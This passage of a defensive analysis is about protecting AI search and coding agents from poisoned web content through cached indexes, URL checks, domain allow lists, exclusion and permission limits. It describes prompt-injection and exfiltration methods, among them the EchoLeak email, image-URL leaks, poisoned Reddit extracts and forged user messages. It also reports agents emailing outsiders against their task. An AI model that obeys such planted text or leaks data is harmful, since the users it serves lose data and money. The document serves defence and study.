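### Searching stored copies instead of live pages

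Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads saved copies of web pages by default instead of fetching them live. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex searches an index of web results that OpenAI maintains, which reduces the agent's exposure to instructions planted on live pages. Users can switch to live search or turn search off.

Codex gained another setting, indexed search, in June 2026. *Indexed Web Search*, an article on Daniel Vaughan's website about Codex, draws on OpenAI's change log and code to describe it. The agent gets current search results but can open only the pages that OpenAI's servers approve, and users can't add others.

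| Setting | Search results | Live pages the agent can open |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | none | none |
| Cached (default) | from OpenAI's stored index | none |
| Indexed | current | those that OpenAI's servers approve |
| Live | current | any |

If a software library changed yesterday, a cached search may miss the change. An indexed search can return a snippet about it even if the agent can't open the page. An attacker can plant text in snippets too, but only a little, and promotional snippets rarely worked in the test of 13 search agents described earlier.

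ChatGPT has a similar option for some business, education, healthcare and government customers. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* presents it mainly as a way to control data, since it makes a user's query less likely to go to an outside search provider. If OpenAI has no stored copy of a page, ChatGPT can't retrieve it, even when the user supplies the exact address. OpenAI doesn't promise to update its copies by any particular time, and the results may not show when it saved them.

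Defaults vary between products, even within one company. OpenAI's web search tool for developers uses live search unless they turn it off. An older version of the tool ignores that setting and always searches live, so a developer who hasn't upgraded could wrongly believe that the restriction is working. By contrast, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses its own stored index and page copies by default when models on its Bedrock service search the web.

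Codex also switches to live search by default when a user gives it full access to the computer. This combination is questionable. Live search exposes the agent to the least restricted web content, so a planted instruction would be more likely to reach it, and full access would let that instruction do more harm if it worked.

### What a stored copy prevents

Stored copies protect against cloaking because an agent that reads only the crawler's copy never sees what the site shows other visitors. They also prevent an attacker from publishing a page and having an agent read it a minute later, because a crawler has to visit the page first.

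However, if a page contains planted text when the crawler visits, the stored copy contains it too. OpenAI warns that stored pages can still include malicious instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found that planted instructions tend to stay on a page for a long time, so a crawler has many chances to collect them.

A stored copy doesn't even shorten the average time for which a temporarily hostile page reaches users. Suppose someone breaks into a gardening site and plants an instruction, and the owner removes it three days later. With live search, the page is hostile for three days. With a crawler that visits every 30 days, there is only a 10% chance that it visits during those three days, but if it does, the copy stays hostile for the next 30. The average is the same:

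$$\frac{w}{T}\times T=w$$

Here $w$ is how long the page is hostile and $T$ is the time between crawler visits. Storing pages makes exposure rarer but longer. This assumes that the attack's timing is independent of the crawler's schedule and that nobody checks the stored copies. Average exposure falls only if the operator rejects hostile pages before storing them or deletes a copy when someone reports it.

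It is unclear how much checking of this kind OpenAI does. *Indexed Web Search* describes the cached pages as sanitised, but OpenAI's *Config basics* says only that the cache reduces exposure, and advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

### Checking a link before opening it

OpenAI also uses a web index to stop agents from leaking private data through URLs. For example, a hostile page might tell an agent to load an image from the attacker's site and add the user's email address to the end of the image's URL. Loading the image sends the whole URL to the attacker's server, which can record it. The user may not notice, since agents can load images in the background.

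OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that runs before an agent opens an address on its own:

1. A crawler with no access to users' accounts or conversations records addresses that it finds on the public web.
2. When the agent is about to open an address, the system looks for exactly the same address in those records.
3. If it is there, the agent can open it, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain something from this conversation.
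4. If it isn't there, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user, who can decide whether to open it.

OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites, though simpler, isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can begin on a trusted site and end on the attacker's. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

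OpenAI also applies the safeguard to pages that agents open in its browser, Atlas, and to searches in Deep Research, its tool for longer investigations.

The check tests only whether the crawler has recorded a page's address, not what the page contains. A recorded page that recommends a harmful weedkiller therefore passes. OpenAI says this explicitly and relies on other defences against misleading pages and planted instructions.

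Leaks also remain possible. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security research blog, describes the attacks as now more complex but the problem as unsolved. In principle, an attacker could publish 26 pages, one for each letter of the alphabet, and wait for the crawler to record them. An agent could then spell out a password by opening the pages in the right order, even though every address was already public.

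### Google's spam policies

Google can enforce its web search spam policies in AI answers by removing pages from its index, because its AI features show only indexed pages. Under these policies, sites that break the rules may rank lower in Search or not appear at all. A page that only ranks lower may still appear in AI answers.

The policies cover the tricks in the test of 1,000 spam sites, including cloaking, keyword stuffing and link farms. They also cover buying a lapsed domain to exploit its old reputation, though search can still return such sites.

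Two of the rules come closer to covering the newer kind of manipulation. One prohibits producing large numbers of pages mainly to influence rankings, whether people or AI wrote them. The other prohibits placing outside material on an established site mainly to benefit from that site's standing. Much of the paid promotion network's output would seem to fall under these rules, although the network published on Chinese platforms and did best with Baidu's assistant.

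It is hard to tell which pages break the rules. A company may pay for an article that is accurate and useful, and a single paid article may look just like an independent review. Tang and colleagues needed the connections between accounts and clients to identify the network.

### Which sites a developer can allow or block

Developers who use OpenAI's or Anthropic's search tools can set their own restrictions. An allow list limits the search to certain sites, and a block list excludes certain sites. The table compares Anthropic's search tool with two OpenAI services, the Responses API (a general service for developers) and the Agents API (for building agents).

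| | OpenAI, Responses API | OpenAI, Agents API | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow list | up to 100 domains | up to 100 domains | yes |
| Block list | up to 100 domains | not among the listed settings | yes |
| Both in one request | yes, in OpenAI's example | – | no, returns an error |
| Limit to one section of a site | not among the listed options | not among the listed options | yes |

OpenAI's example is a search about semaglutide, a diabetes drug. It allows five medical sites, including those of the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The block list is redundant because the allow list already excludes every other site.

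Using an allow list and a block list together makes more sense when a developer trusts most of a site. OpenAI's filter includes subdomains, so allowing a university's domain also allows any student blogs under it. A block list could in principle remove those blogs. Anthropic's tool can't combine the lists, but the developer could allow only the section of the site that contains the lawn guide.

For security, the choice between an allow list and a block list matters more than these details. A block list works only against sites the developer knows about, and an attacker can move to a new domain. An allow list also keeps out hostile sites that nobody has discovered yet. If a search covered only five university sites, someone who owned a thousand spam domains could not get any of them into the results.

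The attacker would then have to get a text onto one of the allowed sites. This is hard on a government health site but easy on a site where anyone can post. Liu and colleagues found that most of the sites AI search tools cite most often let anyone post, so a list of popular sites can still let in many attackers.

Blocking whole sites is also a crude way to deal with paid promotion. Three entries would block all three platforms that Tang and colleagues studied, but they would block honest articles there too. A more precise list could block individual accounts if a platform kept each account's articles in its own section, but it might need nearly 2,000 entries, and OpenAI's list allows only 100. Anthropic gives no maximum in its web search guide, but it warns that a long list can make a search request too large.

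A developer should also check whether other pages replace the blocked ones. As with the vector databases described earlier, a tool that applies its block list after choosing the top results may return fewer of them. OpenAI gives developers a complete list of the addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list it cited. Comparing results with and without the block list could show whether other pages filled the gaps. The complete list can also reveal a hostile page that influenced an answer without being cited.

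Anthropic's tool returns an empty list rather than an error when a search finds nothing. If an allow list is very strict, the developer's software has to check for empty lists. Otherwise the model might answer from memory when the user expects an answer from approved sources.

Restricting an agent's search tool doesn't necessarily restrict its other ways of retrieving pages. Codex can run programs, and a program with network access could download a page that the search tool would never return. OpenAI turns off network access for these programs by default and provides a separate list of permitted domains for users who turn it on. In the search tool's list, an entry for a university's domain also covers its subdomains, but in the list for programs it covers only that exact domain unless the user adds a wildcard. Copying one list into the other could therefore allow too many domains or too few.

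### Limits that an organisation sets

An organisation may not want each developer or employee to decide which sources are safe. According to an October 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation, a developer's request can narrow the organisation's list of allowed domains but can't extend it. If a company allows ten sites, a developer can limit a request to three of them, but adding an eleventh produces an error.

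Amazon's Bedrock service applies the same principle to live search, retrieving material from the outside web only when both the developer's request and the organisation's permissions allow it, according to AWS. In Codex, administrators can limit everyone to cached search, according to Michael Bolin's note on a change to the program's code. The limit holds even when a user gives the agent full access to the computer, a case the default does not cover.

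These rules restrict web search. An organisation that runs its own searchable collection can exclude individual documents. GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant for questions about its website, has a list of content to leave out of its index. *govuk-chat*, the assistant's developer documentation, explains that a page might contain personal data.

To exclude a page, developers add its identification number to the list, which keeps it from being indexed in future. If the page is already in the index, they also run a command that deletes every chunk with that number. Deleting every chunk matters because a long page can have dozens, and any of them could appear in a search. If a page contained someone's home address, deleting only the first chunk might leave the address searchable.

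This is the simplest form of index exclusion, used here to protect privacy rather than to defend against attackers. The same steps would exclude a hostile page once somebody had found it. Exclusion is easier for GOV.UK Chat than for a web search engine, because the government controls what goes on the site and can identify each page by a stable number, whereas a spammer on the open web can publish the same text again at a new address.

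Some documents, such as salary spreadsheets, should be searchable only by certain employees. Excluding a salary spreadsheet from the index would prevent even the payroll team from finding it through search. Permission-filtered retrieval instead attaches a list of permitted readers to each document and searches only the documents that the person asking may open. Two employees who ask the same question can therefore get different results from the same index.

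Permission filtering can also limit how far a hostile document spreads. If an employee saves one in a private folder, colleagues' searches won't return it, but if the folder is shared by 5,000 people, the document could reach all of them. Permissions don't establish whether a document's author is trustworthy.

### An outside email in a company's collection

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search an employee's emails and files to answer questions. In June 2025, Aim Labs, a team of security researchers, described a vulnerability called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), through which an outsider could use a single email to make Copilot leak private information.

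The attacker emailed an employee instructions for Copilot that were worded as if they addressed the employee. This wording helped the email get past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. The email then entered the collection that Copilot searched for that employee. A long email on many workplace subjects could match many questions, since each of its chunks could be retrieved separately.

When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the search could place the email in the same context as confidential material. Instructions planted in the email told Copilot to put private information into the address of an image. When the browser loaded the image, it sent the information to the attacker through a Microsoft service it was set up to trust. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

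Aim Labs found the vulnerability and told Microsoft before publishing. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install an update, and reported no sign that attackers had used it against customers.

Permission filtering could not have stopped this attack, because the employee was allowed to read both the email and the confidential files. Excluding all outside email from the index would have stopped it, but Copilot could then no longer find messages from customers or suppliers. A less drastic option is to avoid putting outside messages and confidential files in the same context. OpenAI similarly advises developers to search the public web and look up private records in separate requests.

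The link check described above works later and would probably have flagged the image's address, since an address containing fresh private data wouldn't already be in a public index. A list of trusted sites would have been weaker, because the attack used a trusted Microsoft service to pass the data on. With either defense, the hostile email would still have taken up space in the context and could have changed Copilot's answer.

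### What publishers can keep out

Publishers also have ways to keep pages out of search. A robots.txt file can set different rules for different crawlers and parts of a site. A "noindex" instruction on a page asks search engines to leave that page out of their index.

Blocking a page in robots.txt can stop a noindex instruction from working, because a crawler has to open the page to find the instruction. Google may then still list the page's address if other sites link to it, though without the page's text. A publisher that wants a page to disappear from Google should therefore allow crawling and use noindex.

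Noindex and robots.txt rules both affect AI answers. Noindex keeps a page out of Google's AI features as well as its ordinary results. OpenAI lists robots.txt rules, login requirements and systems that block bots among the common reasons why a page is missing from offline search or out of date there.

These controls protect the publisher's interests. A newspaper can use them to keep an AI product from summarising its articles, and a clinic can use them for a page not meant for the public. Someone who publishes a false page about weedkillers wants search engines to find it, so they have no reason to use either control. They could even misuse robots.txt to block a search engine with a good spam filter and admit crawlers with weaker checks.

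Readers may get worse results because reputable news sites bar AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do.

Sites that host other people's writing are a partial exception, because their owners can use noindex to protect readers as well. A platform could apply it to articles from new accounts until someone has reviewed them. Visitors could still read the articles on the platform, but search engines that follow the instruction wouldn't pass them to a model. This would make it harder to sell quick placement in AI answers, as in the $14 campaign that Liu and colleagues bought.

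## What does exclusion miss, and what does it cost?

Index exclusion works well when a whole page is hostile and someone has recognised it as such. It is much less effective against a hostile comment under a useful article, or a page that becomes hostile after the operator has checked it. It can't stop text that reaches the model without passing through the index.

### A hostile comment on a useful page

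Anyone can reply to a Reddit thread, and a popular thread is already in the index. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* measured how far one such reply could get with deep-research agents, which run many searches for a single question and write a report with sources. The study tested three open-source agents, all using Google results and GPT-4o-mini, on 176 questions in 11 groups, such as how to cancel a Comcast subscription or where to find Mexican food near Austin.

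Between 17% and 23% of the URLs that the agents retrieved led to user-written pages, more than half of them on Reddit. The agents kept retrieving the same pages when the wording of the question changed. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group of product comparisons. An attacker therefore only needs to add text to one of these recurring pages, and doesn't have to guess what the agent will search for.

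For each group, the researchers chose the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often and added about 13 words to its search-result extract. Their software inserted the words as the results passed to the agent, so they didn't post anything online. One addition, to the extract for a Reddit thread, recommended Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist. The agent's report then recommended the restaurant too and cited the thread.

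| Agent | Runs exposed | Reports naming the invented product, all runs | Reports naming it, exposed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The last column shows the paper's headline range, 38% to 51%. Over all runs, the attack worked 22% to 37% of the time. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, up to three of which ended with about 130 words of hostile text. That text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the attack still worked in 18% to 31% of runs.

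The subject strongly affected how often Co-STORM and STORM named an invented product after retrieving text about it. Co-STORM named an invented roadside assistance service in 67% of reports, and STORM named it in 100%. For an invented cryptocurrency, the figures were 30% and 0%. When Co-STORM was given 460 questions from supplement forums, 10% of its reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

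The set-up partly favours the attacker. The researchers picked their target pages by running the same questions first, and a real search engine chooses which words of a page to show, so a new comment might never appear in the extract. But they always put the hostile text last, which is the worst position for an attacker. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model. Products differ in how much they rely on user-written pages, which made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those cited by OpenAI's version.

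People are already trying this outside the laboratory. After an early draft of the paper came out, moderators of a supplements forum realised that someone was targeting the forum and changed their rules. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI answers stated that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blames this partly on Reddit users who write false posts for AI models to pick up and partly on the AI combining its sources poorly.

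### Why blocking the whole site is too coarse

As a remedy, the same team blocked eight platforms in Co-STORM, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2 because the agent didn't search again to replace the blocked ones. The average score a model gave the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

Blocking may do more harm than such scores suggest. The researchers warn that the scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and would hardly change if first-hand experience were lost. They also tested blocking on only one agent. The harm probably depends on the question. STORM found 48 user-written pages that recurred across the Comcast questions, and only one for weight-loss supplements. Someone who wants to cancel a subscription may learn more from customers who managed it than from the company's own help pages.

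Excluding only the affected page is more precise, but it can still discard a thousand words of genuine advice to remove 13 hostile ones. An operator could also index each comment as a separate chunk, so that the hostile one can be excluded and the rest of the thread kept.

Somebody would still have to recognise a hostile comment in order to exclude it. The hostile comments in the study read like ordinary recommendations and were, if anything, more fluent than the genuine ones. The best of three fluency measures would have ranked a hostile extract as more suspicious than a genuine one only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by guessing.

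An allow list has the same problem, because it lets in any errors on the sites it includes. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* describes an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went unnoticed for more than a decade. An allow list that included Wikipedia would have let in all of them.

Sites can also lose control of their own subdomains. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, describes organisations that stop using a cloud server but forget to delete the record that points a subdomain to it. An attacker who claims the abandoned server then controls a subdomain of a trusted site. An allow list that covers subdomains, as OpenAI's does, would admit that subdomain.

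Even the check for whether a site is trusted can be faulty. Vulners, a database of software flaws, lists a flaw in how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did this. It tested whether an address started with the name of a trusted site, so an address like docs.python.org.example.com would pass, although the owner of example.com controls it.

### Websites that change hands

A website can also become hostile because its owner stopped paying for the domain name. In October 2026, the security company AIR published research on "web holes", its term for search results that lead to domains nobody owns any more. It ran about 2,000 searches that an AI agent might make and checked roughly 6,500 sites that came up. *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 36 of the domains, about one in 180, had lapsed and were for sale.

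Two of the expired domains, pyquestions.com and thestackoverflow.com, came up in results for programming questions. Anyone could have registered either one, put up a page of instructions for coding agents and taken over the old site's place in the results. Antipov (2026) points out in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* that AIR gave no evidence of mass attacks through such domains.

Infoblox, a company that monitors the internet's address system, counted about 65,000 re-registrations of lapsed domains a day in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth of all new registrations, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Spend Nearly $7 Million on Expired Domains* (2026). Many of the buyers are investors, and some are security teams keeping a domain from people who would misuse it, so a change of owner doesn't prove bad intent.

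When someone re-registers a domain, a search operator has good reason to start again. It could treat the domain as a new site by deleting the stored pages and ignoring the old reputation until the new pages pass a check. Until the crawler revisits the site, an agent that uses cached search still gets the previous owner's page.

Search services also return pages already known to be malicious. AIR sent 4,719 coding queries to each of eight services that supply search results to AI agents. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 534 of these searches, about 1.4%, returned such content. The rate ranged from 0.8% to 2.2%, depending on the service. AIR hasn't published its queries or its scanner, so outsiders can't yet repeat the test. If the figures hold up, search services could remove a good part of the risk by keeping their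 indexes clear of pages that have already been identified as malicious.

### Pages that change after the check

A page's content can also change while its owner stays the same. AIR demonstrated this with a skill, a package of instructions that users install in an AI agent. The skill linked to the real documentation of a Google product and passed security scanners. After many people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with one containing instructions for agents to download and run a script. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that the skill reached 26,000 agents.

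The same gap exists between a crawler's visits. If a crawler returns every 30 days, and a page turns hostile at a random time and stays hostile, the next check comes 15 days later on average. Until then, any agent that opens the live page reads content the operator has never seen.

Cloaking, which means showing different pages to different visitors, removes the need to wait. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a site can recognise an AI agent from technical traits of its browser and send it a page with hidden instructions, while people and security crawlers get an identical-looking harmless page. The Hacker News (2025) reports that SPLX, another security company, showed a cruder version in which the site recognises the ChatGPT and Perplexity crawlers by the names they announce. A stored copy does not protect against this version, because the crawler itself collects the hostile page.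 A human reviewer who opens the same address in a browser would find nothing wrong.

One countermeasure is to fetch each page twice, once as an agent and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the results. AIR did this in its test of search services. An operator could also compare a live page with its indexed copy and, if they differ greatly, check the live page as if it were new. But news sites and forums change constantly, so this second comparison would flag many harmless edits.

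### Text that never passes through the index

An agent can reach an address that no search returned, sometimes because the model made it up. When an attacker registers an invented domain, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls it phantom squatting. Different models often invent the same names, so an attacker can predict which ones to buy. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) mentions two real cases, with domains resembling those of a national postal service and a bank.

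Other addresses come from documentation. Programmers often put a made-up address in an example for readers to replace with their own, and sometimes a stranger owns that address. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found such placeholder domains in 359,000 files on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and in 349 agent skills. The domains redirected some visitors to scams.

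A site can also offer AI systems a guide to itself, a file called llms.txt with a description and a list of links. In *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a model 24 tasks about eight sites, always with the same ordinary evidence. When they added a hostile guide file, the model adopted the attacker's answer in 21 of the 24 tasks. When they passed on only the links, without the prose, they confirmed no such case, though one response remained unclear.

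Few systems currently read these files. Qian and colleagues cite a test in which none of 15 AI tools requested one. The result matters more as a warning to developers who plan to use the files.

Email attachments and uploaded files also go straight into the context. The email in the EchoLeak attack passed through a search, but an attachment that a user asks an agent to open doesn't. Qian and colleagues recommend deciding whether to open a link each time the agent is about to do so, wherever the link came from.

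### Answers that go missing or out of date

Every rule that excludes hostile pages also excludes some that users need. For example, a short allow list may include no pages on a rare grass disease. Stored copies of pages may still show last month's phone prices.

Waiting before indexing a new site is an especially awkward rule. It would stop an attacker from getting a domain into answers the day they register it, but CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, notes that legitimate services also start on newly registered domains. If a company launches a product on a new site and the search operator waits 30 days to index it, the official page is missing when people first ask about the product. Older pages take its place in the results, or there are hardly any pages and the question becomes a data void.

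The rule also wrongly favours re-registered domains over new ones. Infoblox warns that reputation systems may do the same. An honest newcomer would wait a month to be indexed, while someone who bought the lapsed domain of a programming site would be indexed at once. It would make more sense to start the waiting period from the latest change of owner.

### What a 0.6% error rate can hide

SearchInject wrongly withheld about 0.6% of clean placements. At that rate, a million clean placements, or 100,000 searches with ten results each, would produce about 6,000 errors. If the errors were spread evenly, they would hardly bother readers, because refill would usually supply another decent page.

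Publishers may see it differently. Suppose the errors are not spread evenly, and divide the million placements like this (the split is invented):

| Publishers | Clean placements | Wrongly withheld | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 990,000 | 4,950 | 0.5% |
| Small or new | 10,000 | 1,050 | 10.5% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 0.6% |

The average is still 0.6%, but small publishers lose more than a tenth of their places. Errors could well be concentrated among small publishers, because a new site has no history to offset a suspicious score, and a small business often repeats the words customers search for, which is one of the things SearchInject counts against a page. Small sites are also already at a disadvantage because AI search engines favor well-known domains.

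Exclusion makes a single mistake more harmful. Suppose a gardening blog gets 20 places a month, all from one article. If a quarantine filter makes a mistake on one query, the blog loses one place. If the operator excludes the article, the blog loses all 20 that month and every month after. A large publisher would notice the drop and complain, but the blogger may never find out. Operators could reduce the harm by measuring errors for each publisher as well as overall, notifying the owners of excluded pages, and letting them appeal.

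Whether losing 6,000 placements is justified depends on what the filter stops. AIR counted 1,026 malicious or risky items in about 282,000 results, or roughly 3,600 per million. A filter that caught 80% of those would remove about 2,900 per million and lose about two good results for each one. That is a good tradeoff for a coding agent that might otherwise install malware, but a worse one for a shopper comparing lawn mowers, who would lose honest reviews to avoid a few advertisements.

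### Who should decide on contested subjects

Some pages are plainly hostile, such as one that tells agents to send money, but others only make a claim that many people reject. Suppose a regulator has approved a weedkiller, but some gardeners and a few scientists say it harms bees. Someone has to decide whether their pages belong in the index.

The argument for strict curation is that the model reads only about ten pages out of billions, so the operator is making a selection whatever it does. If it declines to judge sources, the places go to whoever is best at winning them. Readers of a finished answer are also less likely to compare sources than people looking at a page of links. The supplement test shows the danger on subjects with little good evidence. In the main test, by contrast, the agents hardly ever encountered the hostile text on weight-loss supplements, because they retrieved very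 few recurring user-written pages there.

Supporters of broad indexes can reply that official sources are sometimes late or wrong, and that the first reports of a side effect may come from the people who have it. If one newspaper ignores those reports, a competitor can still print them, but a page left out of a large search index is missing from every answer built on that index, and users can't tell. Strict rules would also affect some subjects far more than others. A ban on user-written pages, for example, would remove about 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions.

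The two sides disagree most about whether a search operator can tell a false claim from an unpopular one, but the operator often doesn't have to. It can establish that a page uses cloaking, a fake publisher or instructions aimed at agents without deciding whether a weedkiller harms bees. For a general search engine, the better rule seems to be to exclude pages for this kind of conduct and handle disputed claims through ranking and clear attribution.

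Excluding pages for practices such as cloaking misses people who sincerely publish a dangerous dose of a medicine, so there is a strong case for answering medical questions from a short list of medical sources. A hospital can also limit its own assistant to such a list without restricting what everyone else can find.

### Can a model learn to ignore planted instructions?

Some hostile text may always get through, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that it may be impossible to build a model that never falls for it. In one of their examples, an email asks an agent to process a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The text is the same whether that claim is true or forged.

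If the agent has no way to check, it must treat both emails alike. Let $p$ be the probability that it pays. Then

$$P(\text{forged request succeeds})=p,\qquad P(\text{genuine request blocked})=1-p$$

The two always add up to 1, so the agent can lower one only by raising the other. If the agent could look up the approval in the company's records, it could lower both. The proof therefore holds only where an attacker can find a claim that the agent can't verify. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, less formally, that such claims will always exist, because each way of checking covers only certain claims.

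Their experiment makes this more plausible. A user asked an email assistant only to read and summarise messages, while an attacking model wrote emails designed to make the assistant send an email. The attacker had three attempts of up to 15 rounds for each of 150 scenarios, and could learn from each failure. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for ordinary emails that claimed authority. The attacks usually forged an earlier message from the user. The best emails, unchanged, also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4.

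This is the same Claude model that endorsed none of the manipulated pages in the test of search agents. The attacker in that test didn't adapt its pages to the model's responses, which probably explains much of the difference. The tasks differ too. An email assistant sometimes has to do what other people's messages ask, but a model answering a question about lawns never needs to obey a web page, so it can refuse all such instructions with little harm to its answers. It can still be fooled, because it has to decide which page to believe, and a forged price announcement can look just like a real one.

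Other researchers reach a similar conclusion from the way models are built. Databases once had a comparable weakness: text typed into a form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by setting the command's structure before adding the user's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix fails for language models because ordinary language has no fixed grammar that separates commands from content. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that process commands and content in the same way, unless something outside the model enforces the separation.

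*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives a further proof about defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. If similar prompts get similar rewrites and safe prompts pass through unchanged, some unsafe outputs must remain. The proof doesn't cover systems that can reject an input, so it is not an argument against filters or index exclusion.

### Limiting what the model may do

None of these results shows how often an attack will work, but they make it unwise to rely on the model alone. The alternative is to assume that some hostile text will succeed and limit what it can do. Researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describe a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk, and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments as a valuable target.

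The limit on an agent's actions can depend on what the agent has read. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a weedkiller and order it. The agent starts with permission to search and to pay, but once it opens a web page, the harness withdraws permission to pay. The agent can then only propose a purchase for the user to confirm. If the page contained a planted instruction to buy something else, the user would see a strange request instead of the agent making a payment.

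The harness should enforce the limit, because a model might not obey one set only in its instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested 100 email threads that combined a permitted request with a request to email an outsider. GPT-5.2 emailed the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Telling the models that outside emails needed approval reduced the rate to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude, and to 12% for GPT-5.2. Software that blocks the email would have stopped the remaining cases.

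AI News describes another design, in which a small, separate model opens web pages and passes plain summaries to the main agent. If a page takes over the small model, that model has no permissions to misuse. But its summary can still carry a false claim, which may be all an attacker needs. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) got coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, to run an attacker's code by feeding them false data instead of instructions. The main agent therefore needs limits too.

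These limits make agents less useful. Users can tolerate confirming every purchase, but there is little point in having an agent if they must confirm every step of a long task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that keeping untrusted text away from the main model also makes it harder to combine information from several sources. It makes sense to save the strictest limits for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

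Limiting a search assistant's permissions doesn't protect a reader who believes a wrong answer. An assistant that can only write text can't send money or delete files, but it can still recommend a weedkiller that would kill the reader's lawn.
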